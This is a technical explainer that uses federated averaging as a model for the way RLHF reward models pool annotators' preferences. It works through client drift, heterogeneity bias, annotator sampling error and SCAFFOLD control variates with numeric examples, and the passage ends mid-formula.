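# Does adding annotators remove the bias from averaging their preferences? Federated averaging as a model for RLHF

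## Federated averaging, preference pools and two kinds of error

Federated averaging trains a single machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a central server averages the copies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to human preferences, is similar: many people judge a model's responses, and one reward model, a learned scoring function, is used to represent all their judgements. In both cases the contributors differ, and adding more of them cancels out only some of the differences. Which ones cancel depends on the kind of error they cause and on what the combined model ought to match.

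### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) developed federated averaging at Google for mobile phones, and described it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. The photos people take and the messages they type are valuable for training image classifiers and predictive keyboards because they differ a good deal from public substitutes such as Wikipedia. They are also private, and there are a lot of them, so the method leaves the data on the phones, which send only model updates to the server.

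This made communication the bottleneck. Phones are often offline, they upload slowly (the paper assumes 1 MB/s or less), and each may take part in only a few exchanges a day. Computation on the phone is negligible by comparison. Ordinary gradient descent changes a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss (its error on the training data), and every step requires an exchange with the server. Federated averaging lets each phone take many steps between exchanges.

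Suppose there are N clients, as the literature calls the participating devices, and client c has its own loss f_c. The server sends its current parameters θ to every client. Each client then takes H gradient steps of size γ on its own data, at each step replacing its copy of θ with

θ − γ∇f_c(θ),

and returns the result. Finally the server averages the N returned models, and the average becomes the starting point for the next round. This notation follows Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, who give every client equal weight and have all of them take part in every round. In McMahan and colleagues' version the server picks a random fraction of the clients each time and gives more weight to those with more data. Either way, the gradients usually come from small random batches of a client's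 data, which makes them noisy.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and two clients have losses ½θ² and ½(θ − 10)², which are minimised at θ = 0 and θ = 10. Both clients start at θ = 4, with step size γ = 0.1 and H = 2 local steps per round. The first client moves from 4 to 3.6 and then to 3.24, while the second moves from 4 to 4.6 and then to 5.14. The server averages 3.24 and 5.14 and begins the next round at 4.19. Further rounds approach 5, which also minimises the average of the two losses. This agreement depends on the two losses having the same curvature.

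If H = 1, averaging the models after one step from a common start is equivalent to averaging the gradients, so the procedure is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss. In one-shot averaging, the opposite extreme, each client trains its model to completion and the server averages the models once. Federated averaging covers the range between these extremes.

McMahan and colleagues found that the extra local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, but the gain depended on how alike the clients were. In one experiment they divided images of handwritten digits among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and counted the rounds a network needed to reach 99% accuracy. Local training cut the count from 626 to 18 when each client had a random share of the images, but only from 483 to 173 when most clients had just two of the ten digits. In the second case, some settings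 with local training needed more rounds than the baseline without it. A likely reason is client drift, in which each local model moves towards its own client's optimum. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) warn in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* that this drift can grow with the amount of local training. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2020) prove in *SCAFFOLD* that it can persist even with exact gradients and every client taking part.

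### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF began with tasks that did not involve language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the program to maximise it. People had to give feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. In some tasks, people found it easier to compare two clips than to score one clip on an absolute scale.

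Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same idea at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and their sequence of steps became the usual pipeline. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with human-written demonstrations of good responses. Next, for about 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked between four and nine of the model's responses. Each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons, and the team fitted one reward model to all the comparisons together. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the policy (the language model, as a rule for choosing responses) to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model from the first step.

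The middle step is the one that resembles federated averaging. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice. For a prompt x and two responses A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response wins about 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and about 95% if it is higher by 3. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt changes no prediction. To fit the model, a developer looks for the reward function r that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all comparisons. Christiano and colleagues amended the model by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers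 at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

A larger assumption is that r is the same for every annotator. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the standard model assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, so two people who choose differently do so only by chance. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) instead give each person a separate Bradley–Terry model, and describe the single fitted reward as belonging to a "mythical user" whose utility best explains everyone's choices.

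We can't tell from agreement rates alone which picture is right. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Suppose every comparison is equally hard. Noisy annotators who share one reward function, and who each pick the better response 84% of the time, would agree on about 73% of pairs. So would a divided group of annotators who never waver, if 84% of them preferred one response in each pair and 16% the other. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money, and single labels from the two groups look the same once the annotators' names are removed.

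Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO fits the policy directly to the same labels, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula and calculates the reward from how much more probable the policy makes a response than the starting model did.

### Variance, bias and three targets

If a bathroom scale reads one kilogram too high and its readings also scatter by about half a kilogram from one weighing to the next, the typical error of one reading is about 1.1 kg. Averaging 100 readings cuts the scatter to 0.05 kg, but the result is still a kilogram too high. More independent data reduce the scatter, called variance, but not the constant error, called bias. The mean squared error of an estimate equals its squared bias plus its variance.

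The 36 comparisons that come from one ranking of nine responses are not independent pieces of evidence. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such comparisons together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by treating all the comparisons for one prompt as a single item.

Labels from the same person are also related, because they share that person's tastes. Imagine that N annotators each give n direct readings of how much better response A is than response B, and that the quantity of interest is the average over a large population from which the annotators come at random. Let s² be the variance between people, v the variance of a single reading around that person's own view, and b an error common to everyone, such as a misleading instruction. The average of all the readings then has

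mean squared error = b² + s²/N + v/(nN).

More labels from the same people shrink only the last term. With 40 annotators whose views have a standard deviation of one unit, the error from having asked these 40 rather than others is about 0.16 units, however many comparisons each labels. More people shrink the last two terms, but neither change reduces b. The formula is only a guide to RLHF because a real preference label is a choice between two responses rather than a numerical measurement. The way choices depend on utility can add further errors.

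Bias must also be measured against a target. A scale that weighs a man with his boots on may give their combined weight exactly but overstate the man's own weight. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as the central statistical difficulty when annotators differ, and they list average utility, subgroup utility and personalised utility among the candidates. Three targets matter for the comparison with federated averaging.

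The pooled optimum, θ*, is the parameter that minimises the average of the clients' losses,

f(θ) = (1/N) Σ f_c(θ).

Mangold and colleagues measure the bias and variance of federated averaging against this point. In the preference setting, f_c(θ) is the expected value of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the comparisons that annotator c would make, where r is the reward function defined by θ. The pooled optimum θ* is the single Bradley–Terry reward model that best predicts the choices of the whole pool. Under standard conditions, the fitted reward model is a consistent estimator of θ*, which means it converges to θ* as labels accumulate, whether or not any annotator's preferences resemble θ*.

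A second target is the annotators' average utility, the mean of u_c(y) over the N annotators, where u_c(y) is how good annotator c finds response y on a common scale from 0 to 1. It accounts for how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. Suppose two annotators rate response A at 0.6 and response B at 0.5, while a third rates A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. Most of them prefer A, but B has the higher average utility, 0.63 against 0.43. The pooled optimum is based on annotators' choices rather than the utilities behind them, and Gölz and colleagues show that a single reward model fitted to comparisons can miss the average-utility target even with unlimited data.

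The third target is the average utility of the people the model will serve. Gölz and colleagues' theory treats annotators as a random sample of that population, so with enough annotators the second and third targets become nearly the same. Hired annotators are not a random sample. Ouyang and colleagues chose their roughly 40 contractors partly by a screening test, and describe them as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. To test whether the reward model generalized to new annotators, they split the annotators into five groups, trained on four, and predicted the choices of the fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the training groups. The drop is small, but all five groups came from the same hiring process, so the test provides little evidence about people outside it.

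The choice of target also determines whether the term s²/N in the formula above counts as error. The term applies when the N annotators represent other people, but it disappears when the target is the average utility of the annotators themselves, because they are then the whole group.

### The correspondence between clients and annotators

In the analogy, each annotator is a client. A pool of N annotators supplies nN labels, where n is the number of labels per annotator.

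| Federated averaging | RLHF |
|---|---|
| Client c, one of N | Annotator c, one of N |
| The client's local data | That person's n labelled comparisons |
| Local loss f_c(θ) | How badly reward model θ predicts that person's choices |
| Pooled optimum θ* | The one reward model that best predicts everyone's choices |
| The server's averaged model | The shared reward model |
| H local steps of size γ | No counterpart in the standard pipeline |

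Much of the analogy between federated averaging and RLHF fits well. McMahan and colleagues expected that no single phone's data would represent the population, that some users would supply far more data than others, and that there would be many more clients than examples per client. Preference data can have the same properties. Gölz and colleagues allow for people who each contribute a single comparison, which is too little to learn any one person's reward function from that person's labels alone.

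The analogy in the last row of the table is weak. Developers usually train a reward model, as Liu and colleagues describe, by gradient steps on small batches of comparisons drawn from the common dataset. Nobody trains a separate copy on each annotator's labels and then averages the copies. The nearest federated equivalent is taking one local step between averages (H = 1). Mangold and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, federated averaging has no bias in that case, however much the clients differ. Client drift could occur in RLHF only if a developer trained separately on each annotator's labels between averages.

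## How local training shifts the average, and when more clients cancel the shift

The two clients in the earlier example had equally curved losses, so federated averaging reached their pooled optimum despite the local steps. Most clients' losses differ in both curvature and the location of their minimum, and the averaged model then settles away from the pooled optimum. Adding clients cancels this shift in some populations and has no effect on it in others.

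### Two clients with different curvature

Let client c have the loss ½a_c(θ − θ_c)², where θ_c is its own optimum and a_c its curvature. The gradient at θ is a_c(θ − θ_c), so each local step multiplies the distance to θ_c by (1 − γa_c). After H steps the client has covered the fraction

w_c = 1 − (1 − γa_c)^H

of the way from the server's model to its own optimum. The server's average stops moving when these pulls balance, Σ w_c(θ_c − θ) = 0, which happens at

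θ = Σ w_cθ_c / Σ w_c.

This is a weighted average of the clients' optima. The pooled optimum θ* is too, but its weights are the curvatures a_c. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (Patel, Glasgow and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula for any number of parameters, with matrices in place of the numbers a_c.

Suppose one client has curvature 1 and its optimum at 0, the other has curvature 3 and its optimum at 4, and the step size is γ = 0.1.

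| Local steps H | Weight of the client at 0 | Weight of the client at 4 | Model settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 2.68 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 2.39 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.01 |

With one local step, the weights are proportional to the curvatures, and the model settles at the pooled optimum, 3. The steeper client gets three times the weight because moving a given distance from its optimum raises its loss three times as much. With more local steps, this extra weight shrinks, because the steeper client gets close to 4 within a few steps and then has almost no gradient left, while the flatter client is still moving towards 0. As H grows without limit, both clients reach their optima, and the server averages 0 and 4 to get 2. One-shot averaging also gives 2, so it doesn't weight clients by how much their loss rises away from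 their optima. The pooled loss is 3 at the pooled optimum and 4 at the one-shot average.

Developers accept the shift because local steps reduce communication. The model needs 21 rounds to cover 99% of the distance to where it settles with H = 1, but only three with H = 10. A smaller step size reduces the shift but removes this benefit. With γ = 0.01 and H = 10, the model settles at 2.93, much nearer to 3, but takes 24 rounds to get there. *Linear Convergence in Federated Learning* (Mitra, Jaafar and colleagues, 2021) calls this a conflict between speed and accuracy.

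Charles and Konečný (2020), in *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods*, explain where the conflict comes from. They prove that, for quadratic losses, federated averaging is equivalent to gradient descent on a substitute loss. Local steps flatten the steepest parts of that loss relative to the rest. In the example, the clients' curvatures of 1 and 3 become about 6.5 and 9.7 when H = 10, so their ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. In a model with many parameters, the same flattening evens out the curvature in different directions, which speeds up descent but also moves the minimum. The clients' step size controls both effects. Patel and colleagues analyse one way round the problem, which is to take many local steps early in training and switch to one step per round at the end.

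Copying each of the two clients a thousand times still leaves the model settling at 2.39, because the numerator and denominator of the weighted average both grow a thousandfold. If the server instead recruits N clients at random from a large population split evenly between the two kinds, the point where the model settles varies from one recruitment to the next, with a standard deviation of about 1.9/√N. It typically lands within 0.19 of 2.39 with 100 clients, and within 0.02 with 10,000. Recruiting more clients reduces this variation but doesn't remove the bias in 2.39 itself.

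### The size of the shift

For small γH, the weight w_c is close to γHa_c(1 − γ(H − 1)a_c/2). The factor in brackets is the effect of taking more than one local step, and it reduces the weight of steep clients the most. Substituting these weights into the balance of pulls shows that the model settles at a distance from θ* of about

(γ(H − 1)/2) × [average of (a_c − ā)g_c] / ā,

where ā is the average curvature and g_c is the gradient of client c's loss at θ*. The gradient g_c measures how strongly client c pulls away from the pooled optimum. These gradients average to zero, because θ* minimises the average loss.

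Mangold and colleagues prove a general version for losses that curve upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount, a property known as strong convexity. They allow many parameters, noisy gradients and losses that are not quadratic. In the long run, the average position of the model differs from θ* by

γ·b_s/(2N) + γ(H − 1)·b_h/2 + higher-order terms.

The vector b_h gives the heterogeneity bias:

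b_h = ∇²f(θ*)⁻¹ · (1/N) Σ [∇²f_c(θ*) − ∇²f(θ*)] ∇f_c(θ*).

Here ∇² is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which replaces a_c when there are many parameters. In words, b_h is the average over clients of each client's difference in curvature times its gradient at θ*, divided by the pooled curvature.

In the two-client example, the curvature differences are −1 and +1, and the gradients at θ* = 3 are 3 and −3. For each client, the product of the two is −3, so b_h = −3/2 = −1.5. With γ = 0.01 and H = 10, the formula gives a shift of −0.0675, and the exact shift is −0.068. With γ = 0.1, the formula gives −0.675, while the exact shift is −0.605. The approximation is less accurate at the larger γ because γH is no longer small.

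The 1/N in b_h turns a sum of N terms into an average, so it does not make b_h shrink as N grows. If the clients are a random sample, b_h approaches its value in the whole population, which may be zero but does not depend on the sample size.

The other vector, b_s, gives the stochastic bias, which exists even when all clients are identical. Noisy gradients keep the model jittering around its resting point. If the loss is steeper on one side, the gradients on the two sides do not balance, and the average position moves towards the flatter side. The bias is proportional to the variance of the gradients and to the third derivative of the loss, which measures this asymmetry, so it is zero for quadratic losses. Averaging over N clients reduces the jitter, so both the leading stochastic term and the variance of the model around its average position fall as 1/N.

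This improvement has a limit because averaging cannot remove a shift that all the clients share. Between averages, each local model fluctuates with the full noise of a single client. If the clients' losses all have the same asymmetry, these fluctuations shift every local model in the same direction. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Das et al., 2022) bounds this effect by a quantity that depends on the noise, the step size γ and the number of local steps H, but not on the number of clients N. The effect is proportional to γ², so it is one of the higher-order terms in the expansion. In one dimension, it becomes larger than the leading stochastic term once N exceeds roughly 1/(γ(H − 1)a), where a is the curvature. For γ = 0.01, H = 10 and a = 1, this threshold is about 11 clients.

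Mangold and colleagues conclude that the bias of federated averaging falls as 1/N, where N is the number of clients, provided the number of local steps, H, is not too large. The heterogeneity term stays below the stochastic one only if (H − 1)·b_h is no larger than about b_s/N. Since H is a whole number, a large pool of clients can meet this condition only if H = 1 or b_h is close to zero.

### What more clients per round can do

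The expansion describes a fixed step size. A developer could shrink the step size as training goes on, and the model would then approach θ*, but slowly. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound on how slowly. Let G measure the size of the clients' individual gradients at the point where they average to zero, and let μ be the minimum curvature. For any G and μ there are strongly convex losses for which federated averaging with two or more local steps has, after R rounds, an excess pooled loss of at least a constant times

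G²/(μR²).

The bound applies even with exact gradients and full participation, and it does not contain N. The error of ordinary gradient descent on the same losses falls exponentially with R. The bound is a worst case, however, and guarantees only that some such clients exist.

In practice a server usually reaches a small share of its clients in each round. Charles and Konečný describe the training of a mobile keyboard that ran for 3,000 rounds with up to 500 phones in each. That is at most 1.5 million phones, for an app with more than a billion installations. With S clients per round out of N, Karimireddy and colleagues bound the number of rounds needed to bring the excess loss down to ε. Two of the terms in their bound come from differences between clients:

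- sampling: (1 − S/N)·G²/(μSε)
- drift: √β·G/(μ√ε)

where β is the maximum curvature. The sampling term arises because the S clients in any one round do not represent all N. It falls as 1/S and vanishes when every client takes part. The drift term does not contain S. Leaving constants aside, larger rounds therefore help until S reaches about G/√(βε), and beyond that point drift determines the number of rounds.

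The two-client population shows the same pattern at a fixed step size. If the server picks ten clients at random in each round, with γ = 0.1 and H = 10, the model keeps fluctuating around 2.39, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. With 1,000 clients per round, the standard deviation is 0.05, but the centre is still 2.39. The typical error relative to the pooled optimum falls only from 0.79 to 0.61, because the shift stays at 0.61.

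Patel and colleagues prove a similar result for convex losses, including those that are completely flat in some directions. They show that the worst-case error of federated averaging is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, a sum of four terms. Only one term depends on the number of clients, N. It comes from gradient noise and falls as 1/√N. The term for differences between clients falls only with the number of rounds, R, as 1/R^(2/3).

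### Clients whose drifts cancel

Federated averaging often works much better in practice than these worst cases suggest. Wang and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a step in many earlier proofs, which bounded the averaged model's drift by averaging the sizes of the clients' individual drifts. If one client drifts ten units left and another drifts ten units right, the average size is ten even though the averaged model hasn't drifted at all.

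"On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data" proposes measuring the shift in the average directly. Every client starts at θ* and takes H local steps with exact gradients and step size γ. The average drift at optimum, ρ, is the distance between the average of the clients' results and θ*, divided by γH. In the two-client example with H = 10 and γ = 0.1, the clients move from 3 to about 1.05 and 3.97. Their average is 2.51, so ρ = 0.49. Earlier bounds relied on the typical size of the clients' gradients at θ*, which is 3 in this example.

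Wang and colleagues then described a population in which ρ shrinks to zero as the number of clients grows. Every client labels an input x by the same rule, y = θ*x + noise, where the noise is independent of x. The inputs can differ between clients by any amount. Similarly, several laboratories might estimate the stiffness of the same spring, each with its own set of weights. Their readings would cover different ranges and contain different errors, but they would all be measuring the same stiffness.

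If each client minimises half its mean squared error, the curvature of its loss is the average of x² over its data, and its gradient at θ* is minus the average of x times the noise. A client with large inputs has a steep loss. Its gradient may also be large, but is positive as often as negative, because the noise is unrelated to the inputs. The gradients of steep clients therefore tend to cancel one another, as do those of flat clients. With M clients and n examples each, Wang and colleagues show that ρ is of order 1/√(nM), while a single client's gradient is typically of order 1/√n. With 10,000 clients, ρ is about 100 times smaller than a typical client's gradient.

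In this population, with exact gradients, more local steps are better. When M is large, each round multiplies the distance to θ* by about the average of (1 − γa_c)^H, so the distance falls exponentially with the number of rounds, and faster when H is larger. Earlier analyses guaranteed only that the error falls as one over the square of the number of rounds.

Client drifts also largely cancel in measurements on real data. Wang and colleagues used two standard federated datasets, FEMNIST (handwritten characters grouped by writer) and a next-word prediction task built from Stack Overflow posts. They trained a model without local steps to approximate θ*, then ran local steps from that point and compared ρ² with the average of the clients' squared drifts. On both datasets, ρ² stayed close to zero as H increased, while the average of the squared drifts slowly grew. During a run of federated averaging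 on FEMNIST, the average of the squared drifts was about ten times the square of the average drift after 50 and 100 rounds. This would help explain their observation that SCAFFOLD, a method designed to correct client drift, does no better than plain federated averaging on many realistic datasets.

In the journal version, Wang, Das and colleagues (2024) named this the client consensus hypothesis and proposed it only for "certain federated datasets". It is plausible for handwriting, because people shape the letter g differently but agree that it is a g. Next-word prediction is a harder test, because two people may well finish the same sentence differently, but the drift was small there too.

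Even a small average drift ρ can move the model far from θ* where the loss is nearly flat, since the bound on that distance contains ρ divided by the minimum curvature.

Mangold and colleagues simulated ten clients without a shared rule, half of which held data with shuffled labels. In this population, federated averaging did show a heterogeneity bias, which SCAFFOLD removed. The bias is consistent with the analysis of Wang and colleagues. They suggest that when the average drift is large, developers consider training personalised models instead of looking for a better way to reach a single global one.

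### Zero drift does not guarantee fast training

Patel and colleagues accept that federated averaging often works well, but dispute that a small ρ explains why. In *On the Still Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning* (2023), Patel, Glasgow and colleagues argued that this explanation may require every client's loss to be strongly convex. Their 2024 paper gives a simple example of what can go wrong when that condition isn't met.

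Suppose a model has two parameters and two clients. One client's loss depends only on the first parameter, and the other's only on the second. Both losses are at their minimum at θ*, so neither client moves when it starts there, and ρ = 0. If the clients start somewhere else and train to completion, each corrects only the parameter its loss depends on. Averaging the two models then moves each parameter halfway to its value at θ*. The error halves in every round, and no amount of local training can speed this up.

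In this case the server could fix the problem by doubling the averaged update. But Patel and colleagues also construct clients with a shared optimum for which, whatever the step sizes, the excess loss after R rounds is at least proportional to 1/R, even with unlimited local steps. An earlier lower bound, in *Sharp Bounds for Federated Averaging (Local SGD) and Continuous Perspective* (2021), left open the possibility that enough local steps would remove this error.

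The objection is more about speed than bias. In both constructions the model approaches the right answer, but slowly, because each client's data contain no information about some directions and local training makes no progress there. This is a realistic worry, since a client with fewer examples than the model has parameters will usually have such flat directions. Wang and colleagues exclude these directions by assuming that every client's loss is strongly convex. Patel and colleagues conclude that a small ρ cannot by itself explain why local steps help when losses are merely convex.

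Their alternative is to limit how much the clients' curvatures differ. For strongly convex quadratic losses, they show that the distance between the pooled optimum and the one-shot average is at most

d·τ/μ,

where d is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of the clients' optima from the pooled optimum, τ is the largest difference in curvature between any two clients, and μ is the minimum curvature. In linear regression, τ reflects differences in the clients' inputs and d reflects differences in their labelling rules. The shift is therefore small if either difference is small. More recent work supports the emphasis on curvature. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) proves that federated averaging can beat the same method without local steps when τ is small, and that a bound on gradient differences at the optimum is not enough to show this. *Revisiting Consensus Error* confirms the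 benefit of a small τ with new upper and lower bounds.

### Correlation decides whether more clients help

The bound d·τ/μ can be far too large. In the two-client example it is 4.5, while the actual distance is 1. It also cannot explain why the shift vanishes as the number of clients grows in Wang and colleagues' population, even though the inputs may differ enormously between clients and each client's small, noisy dataset may put its optimum far from θ*.

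The formula for b_h accounts for both cases. Because the gradients g_c average to zero, the average of (a_c − ā)g_c is the covariance, across clients, between curvature and gradient. In one dimension it follows that

b_h = r·s_a·s_g / ā,

where s_a and s_g are the standard deviations of the clients' curvatures and gradients at θ*, and r is the correlation between them. A bound that multiplies the two kinds of difference, such as Patel and colleagues', leaves out r. It covers the case in which one of the standard deviations is small. Wang and colleagues' clients can have large values of both, but r is zero in the population.

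The two-client example has r = −1, the worst possible value, because the steep client always pulls upwards and the flat one always pulls downwards. Suppose we add a client with curvature 1 and its optimum at 6, and another with curvature 3 and its optimum at 2. The pooled optimum is still 3. There, the two flat clients have gradients of 3 and −3, and so do the two steep ones, so r = 0. Federated averaging now settles at exactly 3 for any number of local steps. Adding these two clients removes the shift, while copying the original pair a thousand times did not, because the new clients supply the combinations of curvature and optimum that the pool lacked.

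When curvature and gradient are uncorrelated in the population, their correlation in a random sample of N clients is of order 1/√N, and the heterogeneity bias shrinks at the same rate. If they are correlated in the population, a larger sample brings the sample correlation closer to that nonzero value, so the bias remains. Such a correlation could easily arise, for example if people who write in a regional dialect also use a wider range of words. Their more varied inputs would make their losses curve more sharply in some directions, and their different usage would pull the model away from everyone else's optimum in those same directions. Recruiting more phones from the same mixture of people would not remove this correlation.

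Zero correlation between curvature and gradient removes only the leading term of the shift. For example, three clients with curvatures 1, 2 and 3 could have gradients of 1, −2 and 1 at the pooled optimum. The correlation is zero, so b_h is also zero. But with γ = 0.1 and H = 10, the model settles 0.03 away from the pooled optimum, and one-shot averaging misses it by 0.11. For quadratic losses, the shift cancels exactly at any H if the gradients at the pooled optimum average to zero within each group of clients that have the same curvature. A shared labelling rule with independent noise meets this condition in the population.

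When losses are not quadratic, their curvature varies from point to point. Two clients with the same curvature at every point but opposite gradients at θ* move apart when they start from θ*, and they reach points where the curvature differs, so their drifts no longer cancel exactly. *What's in a Smoothness Constant?* (2026) proves a lower bound that separates this effect from drift caused by differences in curvature between clients, using losses for which τ = 0 but the gradients at the optimum still differ. For small step sizes the effect is second order in γH, so it matters most when clients train for a long time between averages.

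### Unequal numbers of local steps

So far every client has taken the same number of steps. Real devices differ in speed and in how much data they hold, and if client c takes H_c steps, its weight becomes 1 − (1 − γa_c)^(H_c). For small step sizes this is close to γH_ca_c. The model then settles near the minimum of

Σ H_c f_c(θ),

a reweighted loss in which each client counts in proportion to the number of steps it takes.

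Unlike client drift, this error remains as the step size shrinks, and it occurs even when clients have equal curvature. In the earlier example, two clients have equal curvature and optima at 0 and 10. If the second takes three times as many small steps as the first, the model settles close to 7.5 instead of 5. Thousands of copies of both clients would give the same result. The error can arise even on identical hardware, because if every client makes the same number of passes over its own data, a client with twice as much data takes twice as many steps. If the server also weights clients by the size of their data, that client counts four times as much.

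Mitra and colleagues recount that this problem motivated FedNova, a 2020 method that divides each client's total update by its number of steps before averaging. The division restores the intended weights when step sizes are small, but Mitra and colleagues prove that client drift remains, even with exact gradients. Suppose that in the example with curvatures 1 and 3 and optima 0 and 4, the flatter client takes ten steps and the steeper one takes two, with γ = 0.1. Plain averaging settles at 1.76. FedNova settles at 3.19, much closer to the pooled optimum of 3 but slightly above it. The flatter client moves further towards its own optimum during local training, so its average gradient per step falls further below its starting gradient.

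Unequal participation reweights the loss in a similar way, since a client that joins twice as many rounds has about twice the influence. Charles and Konečný note that in many real systems phones initiate participation, for example when they are charging and connected to unmetered Wi-Fi. If people who rarely meet those conditions also write differently, the model will be biased towards everyone else's writing, and adding users with the same habits will not correct the bias.

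## What control variates correct and what they leave

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed SCAFFOLD (Stochastic Controlled Averaging for Federated Learning) to correct client drift. It stores a control variate for each client, which estimates how that client's gradient differs from the average gradient, and subtracts it at every local step. This removes the heterogeneity bias, but some of the bias from noisy gradients remains no matter how many clients there are.

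### One round of SCAFFOLD

The server keeps a control variate c alongside its model θ, and each client i keeps its own, c_i. (The letter i labels clients in this section, because c now has another meaning.) All of these can start at zero. In each round the server sends θ and c to the participating clients. Client i sets its local model y to θ and takes H steps of the form

y ← y − γ(g_i(y) − c_i + c),

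where g_i is the client's gradient, which may be noisy. Without the last two terms, this is federated averaging. Since c_i estimates the client's own gradient and c estimates the average gradient, the client moves roughly in the direction that the whole pool would choose, without any communication during local training.

After the last local step, the client replaces c_i by one of two rules:

- Option I: c_i ← g_i(θ)
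- Option II: c_i ← c_i − c + (θ − y)/(γH)

Option I computes the gradient at the server's model, which requires another pass over the client's data. Option II reuses gradients that the client has already computed. The distance travelled, θ − y, is γ times the sum of the H corrected gradients, so dividing it by γH gives their average. Adding c_i − c then removes the correction, leaving the average of the client's own gradients during the round. Karimireddy and colleagues say that Option I can be more stable, but they used Option II in all their experiments, which requires less computation.

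The client then sends the server its changes in y and c_i. The server averages the local models as before, and updates its own control variate by

c ← c + (1/N) Σ (new c_i − old c_i),

where the sum runs over the clients that took part. This keeps c equal to the average of all N stored values, including those of absent clients.

Suppose the model has reached the pooled optimum θ*, and each c_i equals that client's exact gradient there, ∇f_i(θ*). These gradients average to zero, so c = 0. The first local step is then

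∇f_i(θ*) − ∇f_i(θ*) + 0 = 0,

and so is every later one. All clients stay at θ*, whatever H is. Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients*, call this value of the correction the ideal control variate.

With exact gradients, strongly convex losses and a small step size, SCAFFOLD can come to rest only at θ*. If c_i no longer changes under Option II, then θ − y = γHc for every client, so all the local models end at the same point. Their average must be θ, so c = 0 and every client finishes the round where it started. A client can do that only if its corrected gradient at θ is zero, so ∇f_i(θ) = c_i. Averaging over clients gives ∇f(θ) = c = 0, which holds only at θ*.

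The two clients from the previous section, with curvatures 1 and 3 and optima at 0 and 4, illustrate this. Their pooled optimum is 3, but federated averaging with γ = 0.1 and H = 10 settles at 2.39. The clients' gradients at 3 are 3 and −3. Subtracting each value from that client's gradient changes the first client's gradient from θ to θ − 3 and the second's from 3(θ − 4) to 3(θ − 3). Both clients now have their optimum at 3, and their curvatures are unchanged.

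SCAFFOLD has to learn these corrections as it runs. If it starts at 2.39 with all control variates at zero, the first round is identical to federated averaging and leaves the model at 2.39, but the clients record control variates of 1.56 and −1.56. The next four rounds take the model to 2.65, 2.83, 2.92 and 2.97. SCAFFOLD covers 99% of the distance to 3 within seven rounds, compared with 21 for ordinary gradient descent at the same step size.

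If H = 1 and every client takes part, the terms −c_i + c average to zero at the server. Tovmasvan, Hanzely and colleagues (2026) note in *SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity* that the method then reduces to ordinary gradient descent on the pooled loss. Standard reward-model training on a common dataset corresponds to this case, so control variates would not change the solution it converges to.

### Communication rounds in theory and on EMNIST

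For federated averaging, Karimireddy and colleagues' bound on the number of rounds contained a sampling term and a drift term, both of which grow with the differences between clients. Their bound for SCAFFOLD contains neither. For strongly convex losses, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of rounds needed to bring the excess loss down to ε is

σ²/(μHSε) + β/μ + N/S,

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise, S is the number of clients per round, and μ and β are the minimum and maximum curvature. The last term is about the number of rounds the server needs to reach every client once. With exact gradients, demanding an excess loss 100 times smaller makes federated averaging's drift term ten times larger, while SCAFFOLD's total grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

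This bound does not show that local steps are worth taking. Woodworth, Patel and Srebro (2020), in *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning*, compared it with a simpler method, minibatch SGD, in which clients compute the same number of gradients at the server's model and the server takes one step. When all clients take part, SCAFFOLD's guarantee is no better. Karimireddy and colleagues did prove an advantage for quadratic losses with exact gradients, where the number of rounds is about

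(β/H + δ)/μ,

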